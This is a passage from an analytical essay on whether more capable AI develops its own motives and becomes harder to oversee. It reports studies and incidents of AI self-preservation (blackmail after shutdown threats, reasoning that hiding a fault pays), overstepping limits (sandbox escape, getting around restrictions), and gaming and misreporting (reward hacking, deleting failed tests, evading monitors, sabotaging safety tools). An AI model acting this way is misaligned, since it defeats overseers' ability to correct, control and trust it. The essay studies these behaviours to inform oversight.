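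Employers group tasks into jobs that suit one person. A machine that did nine tenths of a paralegal's work perfectly but could not interview witnesses would fail Nilsson's test for that job. However, a firm with ten paralegals could give all the interviews to one of them and the rest of the work to the machine. The other nine would lose their jobs to a system that could not do any of those jobs alone. A system can therefore replace many workers without having a human pattern of abilities.

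Dividing the work this way is harder when nobody knows in advance where the machine will fail. A firm can assign witness interviews to a person if the system never does them, but when a system misreads a table once in fifty tries, somebody has to check everything, which may take almost as long as doing the work. Some tasks are also hard to separate. For example, a nurse notices that a patient is confused or short of breath while helping them out of bed.

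A machine with a pattern of abilities unlike a person's can also have its complexity in different places. One that handles documents doesn't need a paralegal's sense of balance, but it may hold far more law, in more languages, than any paralegal could learn. Its learned complexity could be lower or higher than a person's, and the work alone does not require the two to match. The more a job depends on sight, touch and dealing with people, the fewer human abilities a machine can do without.

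## Whether general ability brings motives of its own

The control claim assumes that a machine able to do most jobs would have purposes its employer did not choose. In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, argued that it would not. They wrote that people link intelligence with dominance because our ancestors were often violent primates whose intelligence helped them rise within the group. In their view, evolution gave those ancestors the wish to survive and rise, and intelligence was only a means to those ends, like horns or claws. Machines did not evolve, so Zador and LeCun expect them to have no survival instinct and to serve whatever goals people set.

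Zador and LeCun conclude from examples of intelligent animals that the wish to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants, for example, live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replies that AI systems do undergo natural selection, because companies and armies compete to build them. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* reports his view that this selection will make AI systems selfish and eager to dominate. Selection does not always have that effect, since breeders have selected dogs for thousands of years and most dogs obey. If customers decide which AI systems survive, the survivors might be those that flatter people or are hard to give up, and even a simple system could have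 those traits.

### Any goal with any level of ability

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also separates intelligence from goals, but the separation worries him. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), illustrates this with a self-driving car. Making the car a better driver won't make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17. By the same reasoning, making a system more intelligent won't make it drop a harmful goal. Deutsch would object that a real thinker revises its goals, but the revised goals could still be bad.

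We can't infer much from the thesis about which goals a particular machine will have, because training might make some goals far more likely than others. Under the thesis, a system only needs to be complex enough to represent its goal. A thermostat can't aim at a fair trial because it can't represent one, but a very complex system could have a very simple goal, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible.

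### Reasons to avoid the off switch

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that even a chess robot with no built-in survival instinct would have a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't win games while it is off. Bostrom extended the argument, saying that a system with almost any goal would have reason to keep that goal unchanged, improve its own abilities and gather resources. Russell uses this to answer LeCun, who had said that AI systems would not have destructive "emotions" unless people built them in. Russell thinks such drives will appear anyway, as subgoals of whatever objective people give the system.

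Whether resistance is worthwhile depends on what the system stands to lose. It gains by preventing a shutdown if:

p × V > C

where p is the chance that people would otherwise switch it off, V is how much of its goal it would then fail to achieve, and C is what the resistance costs it. Suppose a system's goal is to pack a million parcels this year, and it has a fault. If there is a 5 percent chance that managers will notice and switch it off halfway through the year, its expected loss is 25,000 parcels. If hiding the fault takes as long as packing 100 parcels, hiding it pays. A system that aims only to pack the next parcel has almost nothing to lose. Developers can raise C by penalising deception, but they can penalise only the deception they detect.

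Alex Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, under certain symmetry conditions, most goals favour keeping options open. For example, if an agent ranks 100 final outcomes in random order, and being switched off is one of them, it has a 1 percent chance of ranking that outcome highest. But training does not pick goals at random, and Turner has since warned against using the theorem to predict how trained systems will behave.

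The argument requires a goal that extends well into the future and a world model that includes the off switch, but not a human-like mind. A fairly simple program could meet both requirements, while an enormous translation system might not. Richens and colleagues proved, under their assumptions, that an agent that is good at long series of subgoals must have some kind of world model, so greater ability does bring part of the danger.

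Rodney Brooks doubts that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding that it was causing people problems. Russell replies that the program might understand this perfectly well. If its objective left out something people valued, the damage would not count as a problem for the program.

### How much information human values take

Developers might therefore try to put everything that people value into the objective. Yudkowsky has long argued that this would take a lot of information, because no short rule captures human values. In one of his examples, a man asks a wishing machine to get his mother out of a burning building but doesn't specify that she should survive, and the building explodes and throws her out. In another, a future built on every human value except a dislike of boredom might consist of one perfect experience repeated forever.

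This argument is about the description length of human values, not the machine's. A very simple machine would need the same information to pursue those values, and might not have room for it. The innate part of that information has to fit in the genome, so it is probably modest in size, and culture and experience supply the rest.

A system that has already learned a lot about people may need very little extra information. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, argued that GPT-4 could judge everyday moral cases about as well as most people, so specifying human values had turned out to be easier than Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected an intelligent machine to understand human values. The difficulty, he said, was making it act on them. In terms of description length:

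K(values | what the system knows) ≤ K(values) + c

The left side is the length of the shortest description for a reader who already has the system's knowledge, and it could be tiny. If a network represents a million concepts and one of them is what people really want, about 20 bits are enough to identify it.

The hard part is finding the right 20 bits, because "what people want" and "what people approve of when they check" may be similar concepts that lead to the same behaviour throughout training. Greater learned complexity therefore makes a good motive easier to specify, but it also increases the number of wrong motives that training could produce.

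### How narrow training changes a model's character

Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 how easily training can do this. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, about 20 percent of its answers were harmful or hostile, compared with none of the original model's. Some said that AI should enslave people. When the users in the examples asked for flawed code to teach a security class, the training had no such effect.

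The model had apparently learned what kind of assistant it was supposed to be, as well as how to write bad code. Researchers at OpenAI later found that such training strengthened a pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters. A few hundred good examples were enough to undo the change. Making the change and undoing it both took little training and barely altered the model's complexity.

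The evidence on size is mixed. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad medical advice and risky financial advice, in models from half a billion to 32 billion parameters. Some of these models gave misaligned answers, ones that went against what people wanted, up to 40 percent of the time. The smallest has about a two-thousandth as many parameters as Mistral Large 4, so the effect needs little complexity. But Betley and colleagues found it stronger in more capable models, and GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time. More capable models may generalize more readily from narrow examples.

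Developers can also cause such a change by accident, when a flawed test rewards cheating. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding environments from Claude's development, where cheating earned rewards. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model went on to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do this. It tried to weaken a tool for detecting cheating in 12 percent of the trials that gave it the chance.

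When MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. The security class in Betley's experiment had much the same effect. A model trained on a great deal of human text has learned that people who cheat or plant flaws in secret tend to be untrustworthy in other ways, and it seems to apply this to itself. Byrnes would expect this, since he thinks language models get most of their habits from people.

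### Blackmail and workarounds

Some models have also behaved as if they wanted to survive. The Jerusalem Post reports that in 2025 tests set in a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96 percent of scenarios. In one run, the model read emails suggesting that it would be shut down and threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. Models from other developers behaved similarly.

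Omohundro's argument would explain this, but Anthropic has a different explanation. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company thinks the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. The company also says it has removed the behaviour from newer models. If Anthropic is right, the model was imitating those portrayals, not reasoning that a shutdown would defeat its goals. Developers can train away such a habit, but a subgoal of avoiding shutdown may come back whenever it helps with a task.

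The models' behavior in the 2026 incidents looks more like the pursuit of subgoals. In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had gained access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

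The models kept to the exercises they had been given, and some tried to stop. One ended its attack when it realised that its environment was real, though it carried on in most re-runs. Anthropic found no sign of other goals, of coordination between models or of attempts to evade oversight. In the worst case, however, Claude Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for something it needed for its assigned task, which is the kind of resource gathering Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Mythos 5 also kept stating that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it was not. When Anthropic re-ran the model with clearer evidence, its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

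The UK AI Security Institute had a similar experience with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of the institute's 43 runs. Both organisations had removed the safeguards against cyberattacks that come with Anthropic's released models.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases. For example, Claude got around restrictions to reach data and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. Getting around a restriction to finish a task shows no wish to dominate anyone, as Zador and LeCun would expect, but it does show that a system can cause trouble without that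 wish.

Some cases don't involve an assigned task. In case studies from 2026, Anthropic describes models that acted against users' instructions to protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human coworker. These studies looked for concrete examples, so they don't show how common such behaviour is.

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2 percent of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2 percent. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert and reported that the conversion was complete. Human staff sometimes behave this way too, and such conduct requires no plan beyond finishing the current task.

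### From 39 percent to 3.1

Anthropic has measured how often its models use things outside the limits set for them, and the rates have fallen steeply. Testers put a model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks it can reach. They deliberately weaken the sandbox and leave something useful outside it, such as a file or a login credential. In one set of more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5 used outside material in 39 percent (roughly 700) and Mythos 5.2 in only 3.1 percent (roughly 56), a difference far too large to be due to chance.

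A second test, Siren, gives six models the same set of about 1,700 scenarios. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures for both tests. Misaligned use means using outside material in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed.

| Model | Used outside material (first test) | Misaligned use (Siren) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
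| Mythos 5.1 | not given | 12.7% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

The range in the last column covers all the newest models together. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) points out that these models still reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of the Siren scenarios. But they rarely misuse what they find there.

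Meanwhile, the models became more capable. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model found 89.6 percent of 1,829 known software flaws, against 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it also produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, while earlier agents had taken eleven days. If unwanted behaviour always grew with ability, such behaviour should have become more common.

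Ability is only a rough measure of complexity, since a model can improve without getting bigger. Anthropic is also unsure why its newer models behave better. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* that the company thinks training on boundaries may have helped, along with causes it has not yet identified.

Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative. In its September assessment, Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning, the habit of reading evidence in whatever way favours continuing the task. Every model also became 68 to 96 percent less likely to reach outside the sandbox when the testers described it and listed six rules about its limits. Removing deadlines and warnings about costs changed the rate by at most 6 percentage points. But in five of the six models, the rate fell by 23 to 26 percentage points when the testers removed text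 that gave the model broad authority over its machine or told it to search thoroughly. The models seem to have reached outside largely because they took their instructions as permission.

Misaligned use by Mythos 5 fell from 25.8 percent to 0.1 percent with these rules, a tool for reporting weaknesses, and an automatic check on actions. The model's weights and learned complexity stayed the same. Part of the fall came from the automatic check, which blocks actions without changing motives. Even so, the same model can behave very differently depending on what people tell it and what they let it do.

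### What the newer model suspects

A model might also behave well because it has guessed that it is being tested. The blogger cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic hardly estimates how such awareness changes the behaviour of Mythos 5.2. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic's reviewers judged that awareness of a test had influenced a real choice in 43 percent of the audit transcripts, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

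A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 never uses outside material when it suspects a test, and otherwise behaves exactly like Mythos 5. If s is the share of scenarios in which it suspects one, then:

rate = 39% × (1 − s)

If the model suspected a test in 43 percent of scenarios, suspicion alone would lower the rate to about 22 percent, which is much higher than the measured 3.1 percent. For suspicion alone to explain the whole fall, the model would have to suspect a test in 92 percent of scenarios. The 43 percent figure comes from a different set of tests, so this calculation is not conclusive.

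Suspecting a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. In the 2025 blackmail tests, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was a test. Mythos 5, however, used its belief that it was in a simulation as an excuse to carry on. When Anthropic recreated that incident, Mythos 5 took seriously harmful actions in about 80 percent of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30 percent. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the results may not show how they would act in the real world.

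Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models in their OpenAI study did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work, the opposite of what most people fear. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results, and telling it the wrong purpose made them worse. A model that correctly infers that a sandbox test is about boundaries might therefore do better in the test than in real work.

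Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about the cause of the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports two possible explanations, better training and awareness of the test. Test awareness may become harder to rule out. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn describes a training run in which awareness of testing grew even though his team had removed every example that showed it. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means only that the model scored better on tests somebody built.

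Training still probably accounts for much of the fall from 39 to 3.1 percent. For suspicion to explain the fall instead, it would have to decide the outcome in nearly every scenario, and the experiments with added training and clearer rules also point to training. This shows that developers can reduce a particular kind of misbehaviour while a model's ability rises, at least once they know what to look for. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed the severe behaviour behind the cybersecurity incidents.

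### Evidence about systems that do not exist yet

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a post from December 2023, argues that none of these results tells us much about future AI, because the dangerous systems would be ones that plan in secret and pursue goals as people do. It compares learning about such systems from language models to studying gorilla brains to win philosophical debates with humans. On this view, language models are safe because they can't plan and pursue goals in this way, and for the same reason they will never be fully general. The post also argues that researchers who remove this limit to make AI more capable will make it dangerous too, perhaps without noticing.

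The post also predicted that language models would not produce "stellar scientific discoveries". The Riemann proof makes that prediction hard to defend. Either the limit on ability has gone and the models should now be dangerous, or the limit on ability was never the same as the limit on danger. The incidents of 2026, in which models worked towards harmful ends for many hours, give some support to the first possibility, while the fall in misaligned use supports the second.

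A commenter on the post replied that an AI system does not have to be smarter than people to be extremely useful, and that it might take over all human research while doing its serious planning in readable language. The commenter put the chance of this at around 15 percent, and another reader thought it much higher. If so, the record of current models would be directly relevant, since people could read the plans. But Anthropic found weak signs that Mythos 5's statements about being in a simulation did not match the model's internal state, which is a reason for caution about relying on readable reasoning.

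The post's author conceded that the title might not be the most accurate, but stood by the main point that the limits of current systems may not apply to later ones. The commenter agreed in part. The good behaviour of ordinary chatbots is weak evidence about much more powerful systems, but careful experiments that deliberately create a bad trait, such as Betley's and MacDiarmid's, can teach us more. These experiments don't rely on the assumption that current models are safe, and they show that a developer can change a model's motives unintentionally.

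## Whether a more complex system is harder to control

A system could be hard to control because its behaviour is complex, even if training gave it no bad motives. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, made this claim in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), writing that complex behaviour is usually difficult to direct to specific tasks, as people know from dealing with each other. Engineers normally avoid this problem by building systems whose behaviour they can foresee, so the behaviour has to be fairly simple. Wolfram therefore expected general human-like thinking to be easier to reproduce than a version that does only the tasks somebody wants.

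Behaviour can be complex in this sense even when a system's description length is tiny. Wolfram's rule 30 produces rows of black and white cells, in which each new cell's colour depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. The new cell is black if the left neighbour is black and the other two cells are white, or if the left neighbour is white and at least one of the others is black. The rule takes eight bits to write down, but from a single black cell it produces a pattern that looks largely random. Wolfram believes the only way to find out what the pattern will look like is to run the rule step by step.

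If he is right, recipe complexity is a poor guide to how predictable a system is. But people control many things they can't predict. Anyone running rule 30 can stop it by closing the program. Nobody could have predicted the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, yet a computer could check every line. Language models also behave in complex ways, and people use ordinary instructions to direct them to thousands of specific tasks, though not with perfect reliability.

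### What a controller has to match

W. Ross Ashby worked out an exact limit on control in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He called it the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of different states something can be in.

Suppose six kinds of weather would each leave a greenhouse at a different temperature. The gardener can either leave a heater off or turn it on, which adds 2 degrees.

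| Weather | Heater off | Heater on | Gardener's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10° | 12° | On: 12° |
| 2 | 12° | 14° | Off: 12° |
| 3 | 14° | 16° | On: 16° |
| 4 | 16° | 18° | Off: 16° |
| 5 | 18° | 20° | On: 20° |
| 6 | 20° | 22° | Off: 20° |

By choosing well, the gardener can reduce six temperatures to three, but no further. At either setting, each kind of weather gives a different temperature. Any one temperature can therefore occur in at most two kinds of weather, once with the heater off and once with it on, so six kinds of weather must produce at least three temperatures. In general:

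number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

A third setting that added 4 degrees would bring the minimum down to two temperatures. With six suitable settings, the gardener could keep the greenhouse at a single temperature.

This limit assumes that the same response to two different disturbances never gives the same outcome. If thick glass made the weather matter less, so that at any one setting two kinds of weather led to each temperature, the minimum would be 6/4, which rounds up to two. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* therefore rejects a popular version of the law, that a controller needs at least as much variety as its disturbances. For example, a bacterium finds food and avoids many kinds of poison with only two actions, moving more or moving less. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology" and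 warns that it can lead designers to overlook other ways of controlling something. Ashby would have accepted part of this criticism, since he wrote that the law is about possible arrangements in a table and does not depend on experiment.

Ashby thought that very large systems were hard to regulate because of the variety in their disturbances, not because of size itself. A system with more parts does tend to have more varied disturbances. For the owner of an AI system, these include all the different ways its work could go wrong. Most differences inside the system never affect anything the owner cares about, so a trillion parameters don't produce a trillion disturbances.

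One response can also deal with many disturbances at once. If a bank requires a second signature on large payments, no single employee can empty an account, whether out of greed or because of a forged email. Cutting off an AI system's internet access or shutting the system down works the same way. But such coarse responses stop useful work. If the owner wants the work done properly, and each kind of mistake needs its own correction, the supervisor needs a much wider variety of responses.

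Ashby also explained how people can control something without dealing with every disturbance themselves. They choose the outcome and a regulator copes with the disturbances, as a thermostat does in a room or a good employee does for a manager. The regulator's complexity then increases their control. An assistant that can handle a thousand unexpected problems is easier to use than one that has to ask about each, provided it aims at the outcome its user chose. If it doesn't, its own decisions become disturbances, and a more capable assistant can produce more of them.

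*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) shows that the more a regulator shortens the description of a system's output, compared with leaving the system alone, the more likely it is that the regulator and the system share a lot of information. This suggests that a supervisor who only has to prevent a few bad outcomes may need to know little about the rest of the system.

Whether people need to control AI directly depends on their goals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people could keep control of what they care about, such as their food supply, without directly controlling the AI systems involved. But even quite weak AI could cause them to lose that control. To stay in control, people need to notice what is happening, decide what to do and act on the decision. A fairly simple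 program could disrupt this process by filling a company's accounts with wrong figures.

### An AI and a worker of equal complexity

Suppose a paralegal and an AI system do the same work and are equally complex by every measure. If one is harder to control, the reason must be something other than complexity.

In some ways an AI is easier to control than a person. Its developer can test copies of it thousands of times, always from the same starting state, whereas a job applicant remembers the first test. Suppose an AI leaks no client secrets in 3,000 realistic tests. If its true leak rate were 0.1 percent, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing them all, so the true rate is probably lower. This reasoning fails if the model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. Even a rate of 0.1 percent would mean a thousand leaks in a million cases, which a widely used system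 could reach quickly.

A developer can also retrain a system that fails or restore an earlier version, while a manager can only persuade, train or dismiss an employee. The developer can record all the activity inside the network, though researchers can still explain only a small part of it. These advantages exist because the system is software. Greater complexity makes them less useful because there are more situations to test and more activity to explain, but it also makes a human mind harder to test and explain.

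Speed makes the AI harder to control. If a supervisor takes an hour to notice a mistake, a paralegal who makes one decision a minute has made 60 more decisions by then, and a system 50 times as fast has made 3,000. Speed also makes very simple programs harder to control. In 2012, faulty trading software far less complex than a paralegal cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes.

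Copies of an AI system also repeat each other's errors. Suppose that each of 100 paralegals has a 1 percent chance of misreading a new court rule. If they read it independently, about one will get it wrong, and a colleague will probably notice. If 100 copies of an AI system have the same chance of error, they will usually all get it right, but there is a 1 percent chance that they will all get it wrong and none will catch the mistake. The average number of errors is the same, and one correction can repair every copy, but the scale of use makes the worst case much worse. Using several models from different developers may help less than it seems, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer.

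The paralegal also needs wages, could go to prison for fraud and will want a good reference for the next job. These incentives work on most people whatever their private motives, and the contracts in the principal–agent literature depend on them. An employer can't rely on them with an AI system, which doesn't need money to live and has no career to protect, but the system also has no gambling debts that might tempt it to steal and won't leave for a competitor. A court can fine the company that runs the system, which gives the company a reason to control it but may not matter to the system. People and the system respond to different incentives because they lack shared interests, and this would still be true if the system were much simpler.

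### What doubled output did to code review

Fast workers can overwhelm their supervisors even when nobody is hiding anything. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

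The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. At the level of AI use in April 2026, reverts per developer had grown 1.4-fold, while pull requests as a whole had grown 1.8-fold. After submitting an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

Meanwhile, people reviewed a smaller share of the code. The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

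| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

Given these figures and the growth in volume, the number of pull requests without any human review rose about ninefold. People still reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before. In Ashby's terms, the disturbances had grown faster than the reviewers' capacity, and the company coped mostly by adding automated regulators.

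The steady revert rate is encouraging, since a sudden fall in quality would probably have raised it. But developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, and a flaw an AI agent had hidden well might stay in place for years. He and colleagues point out that their measures miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code, so they can't rule out a loss of quality. In any case, the pressure on reviewers came from the amount of code, so a simple program that produced as many changes would have overloaded them too.

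Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects at 224 organisations and measured the share of pull requests that a person other than the author had formally reviewed. This share stayed at about 80 percent for code with no trace of AI. It was typically about 8 percentage points lower for code with such traces, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. For developers who ran fleets of agents, the share fell below 30 percent. These developers' share was only about 50 percent in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so agents may explain only part of the difference.

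### Judges that know less than the system

A supervisor with plenty of time may still be unable to tell good work from bad. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides between them. They hoped that exposing a false claim would be easier than defending one.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested AI debate on scientific and technical subjects that few people know much about. By design, about half the judges began with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated in three short turns each, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. Reading the debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Talking to a single AI adviser, which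 argued for either the true or the false statement, did not help.

The improvement is modest. The judges were still wrong more than four times in ten, which is only slightly better than choosing between two options by tossing a coin. A weighted vote among several people was right most often, 65.3 percent of the time.

Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models already knew most of the answers, so debate had fewer errors to correct. Carro and colleagues also let panels of judges discuss their answers. In panels of similar judges, an outnumbered judge who was right gave way more often than one who was wrong. In more diverse panels, outnumbered judges gave way more often when they were wrong.

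Weaker AI judges can do better when the answer is easy to check. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the critic made the judge clearly more accurate, mainly because the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. One of these judges, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5 percent of the puzzles, while the model it supervised solved 62.5 percent. The critic could point to a place where a proposed solution failed, so the judge didn't need to solve the puzzle itself.

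In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings. Legal strategies and business plans rarely have a single decisive flaw, so the benefit may not carry over to much of what task-general AI would do.

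Elasky and colleagues also report an earlier result from Engels and colleagues (2025), who tested oversight in four games, including debate and detecting hidden flaws in code. In every game, oversight succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger. This is good evidence that greater ability makes supervision harder when the supervisor doesn't improve too. But a system can become much better at a game without becoming more complex, so the result doesn't show whether complexity makes supervision harder.

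An owner could add more AI judges, but they may all miss the same errors. If two judges each miss 10 percent of errors independently, only 1 percent get past both. A second judge that misses exactly the same errors as the first adds nothing. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of that judge's confident errors.

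Giving a judge better information may help more. Ashby proved that a regulator reacting only to outcomes cannot be perfect, because it acts after something has already gone wrong. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) applies this to AI judges that see a piece of work but not the instructions behind it. Showing a judge 63 percent of an instruction's requirements helped nearly as much as showing all of them, so a supervisor may not need complete information.

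A supervisor may not need to see inside the system either. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats a conversation with an AI as a series of checks by a person. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these two failures together give a false claim at most a 25 percent chance of passing each check, and the checks are independent, the claim has at most about a 0.1 percent chance of passing five, however complex the system that made it. The method works only if a person can check the claims and the checks don't all fail for the same reason.

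### Treating models like staff

Companies already have ways of limiting the damage a trusted employee can do. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Satya Nadella (2026), who runs Microsoft, proposes using them for AI. He reasons that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under someone else's control, and he doesn't assume that models are malicious.

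Under Nadella's proposal, each model would have its own identity and limited permissions, and every meaningful action would leave a record that nobody can alter. No model would check its own work, and an authorised person could always stop it in the middle of a task. The controls would sit outside the model, where it can't change them. Nadella also wants companies to use models to test each other, but warns that using one opaque model to watch another gives people "nested black boxes".

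Most of these measures would work on a system of any complexity, because they limit what it can do and don't require anyone to understand why it acts as it does. They are weaker when a system does most of a company's work, since it then needs most of the company's permissions. An employee who approves payments, writes the software and answers the auditors can do far more harm than one who can only read invoices.

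Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, sets out how the company's own models should behave. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This is stricter than an employment contract, since an employee can object to an order or resign. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training at the time of publication, so it is too early to tell whether models will follow it.

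### Yampolskiy's worst case

In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy doubts that any such measures will be enough. He distinguishes between limiting what a system can do, as Nadella proposes, and shaping its goals, as Microsoft's code is meant to do. He says researchers generally agree that limits are only a temporary measure against a superintelligence. He also thinks no one has shown that such a system can be controlled, even in principle, and concludes that people can make AI safer but never completely safe.

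One of his arguments is that no system can obey every possible order. If someone tells it to disobey, it breaks the order whether it obeys or not. This is correct, but it is equally true of soldiers and secretaries, and people still manage to run armies and offices.

Yampolskiy's main argument concerns the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He chose it because a method that worked there would also work on easier cases. But even if nobody can control the worst case, people may still be able to control many easier ones, and he agrees that a program that plays noughts and crosses is fully controllable. He leaves the cases in between for later work, including a system that can just about replace a paralegal, so his conclusion doesn't settle whether people could control such a system.

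Yampolskiy's demand for complete safety also makes more sense for a superintelligence than for an office worker. Employers never fully control their staff, but they can usually recover from what an employee does wrong. If a failure could end civilisation, even a small risk adds up. A 1 percent chance of disaster each year becomes a 63 percent chance over a century. Yampolskiy is right that partial control would be inadequate in that situation. But the need for complete safety comes from the system's power, so a simple system in charge of nuclear weapons would have to meet the same standard.

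### What faithful service is worth to an ant

Yampolskiy asks whether people could make a superintelligence serve them. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, assumes they could and asks whether the result would be worth having. He imagines, in seven short memoirs by humans, that ants have somehow made humans serve them.

In the first, the humans build bridges for the ants' colonies and spear anteaters with great satisfaction. They never study disease, because ants have no idea of it, so when the ants start dying in large numbers, the humans don't know what to do. In the second, the humans can act more freely but get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters and release them next to the colonies to have more to kill. The ants could never have foreseen this and can't understand it afterwards.

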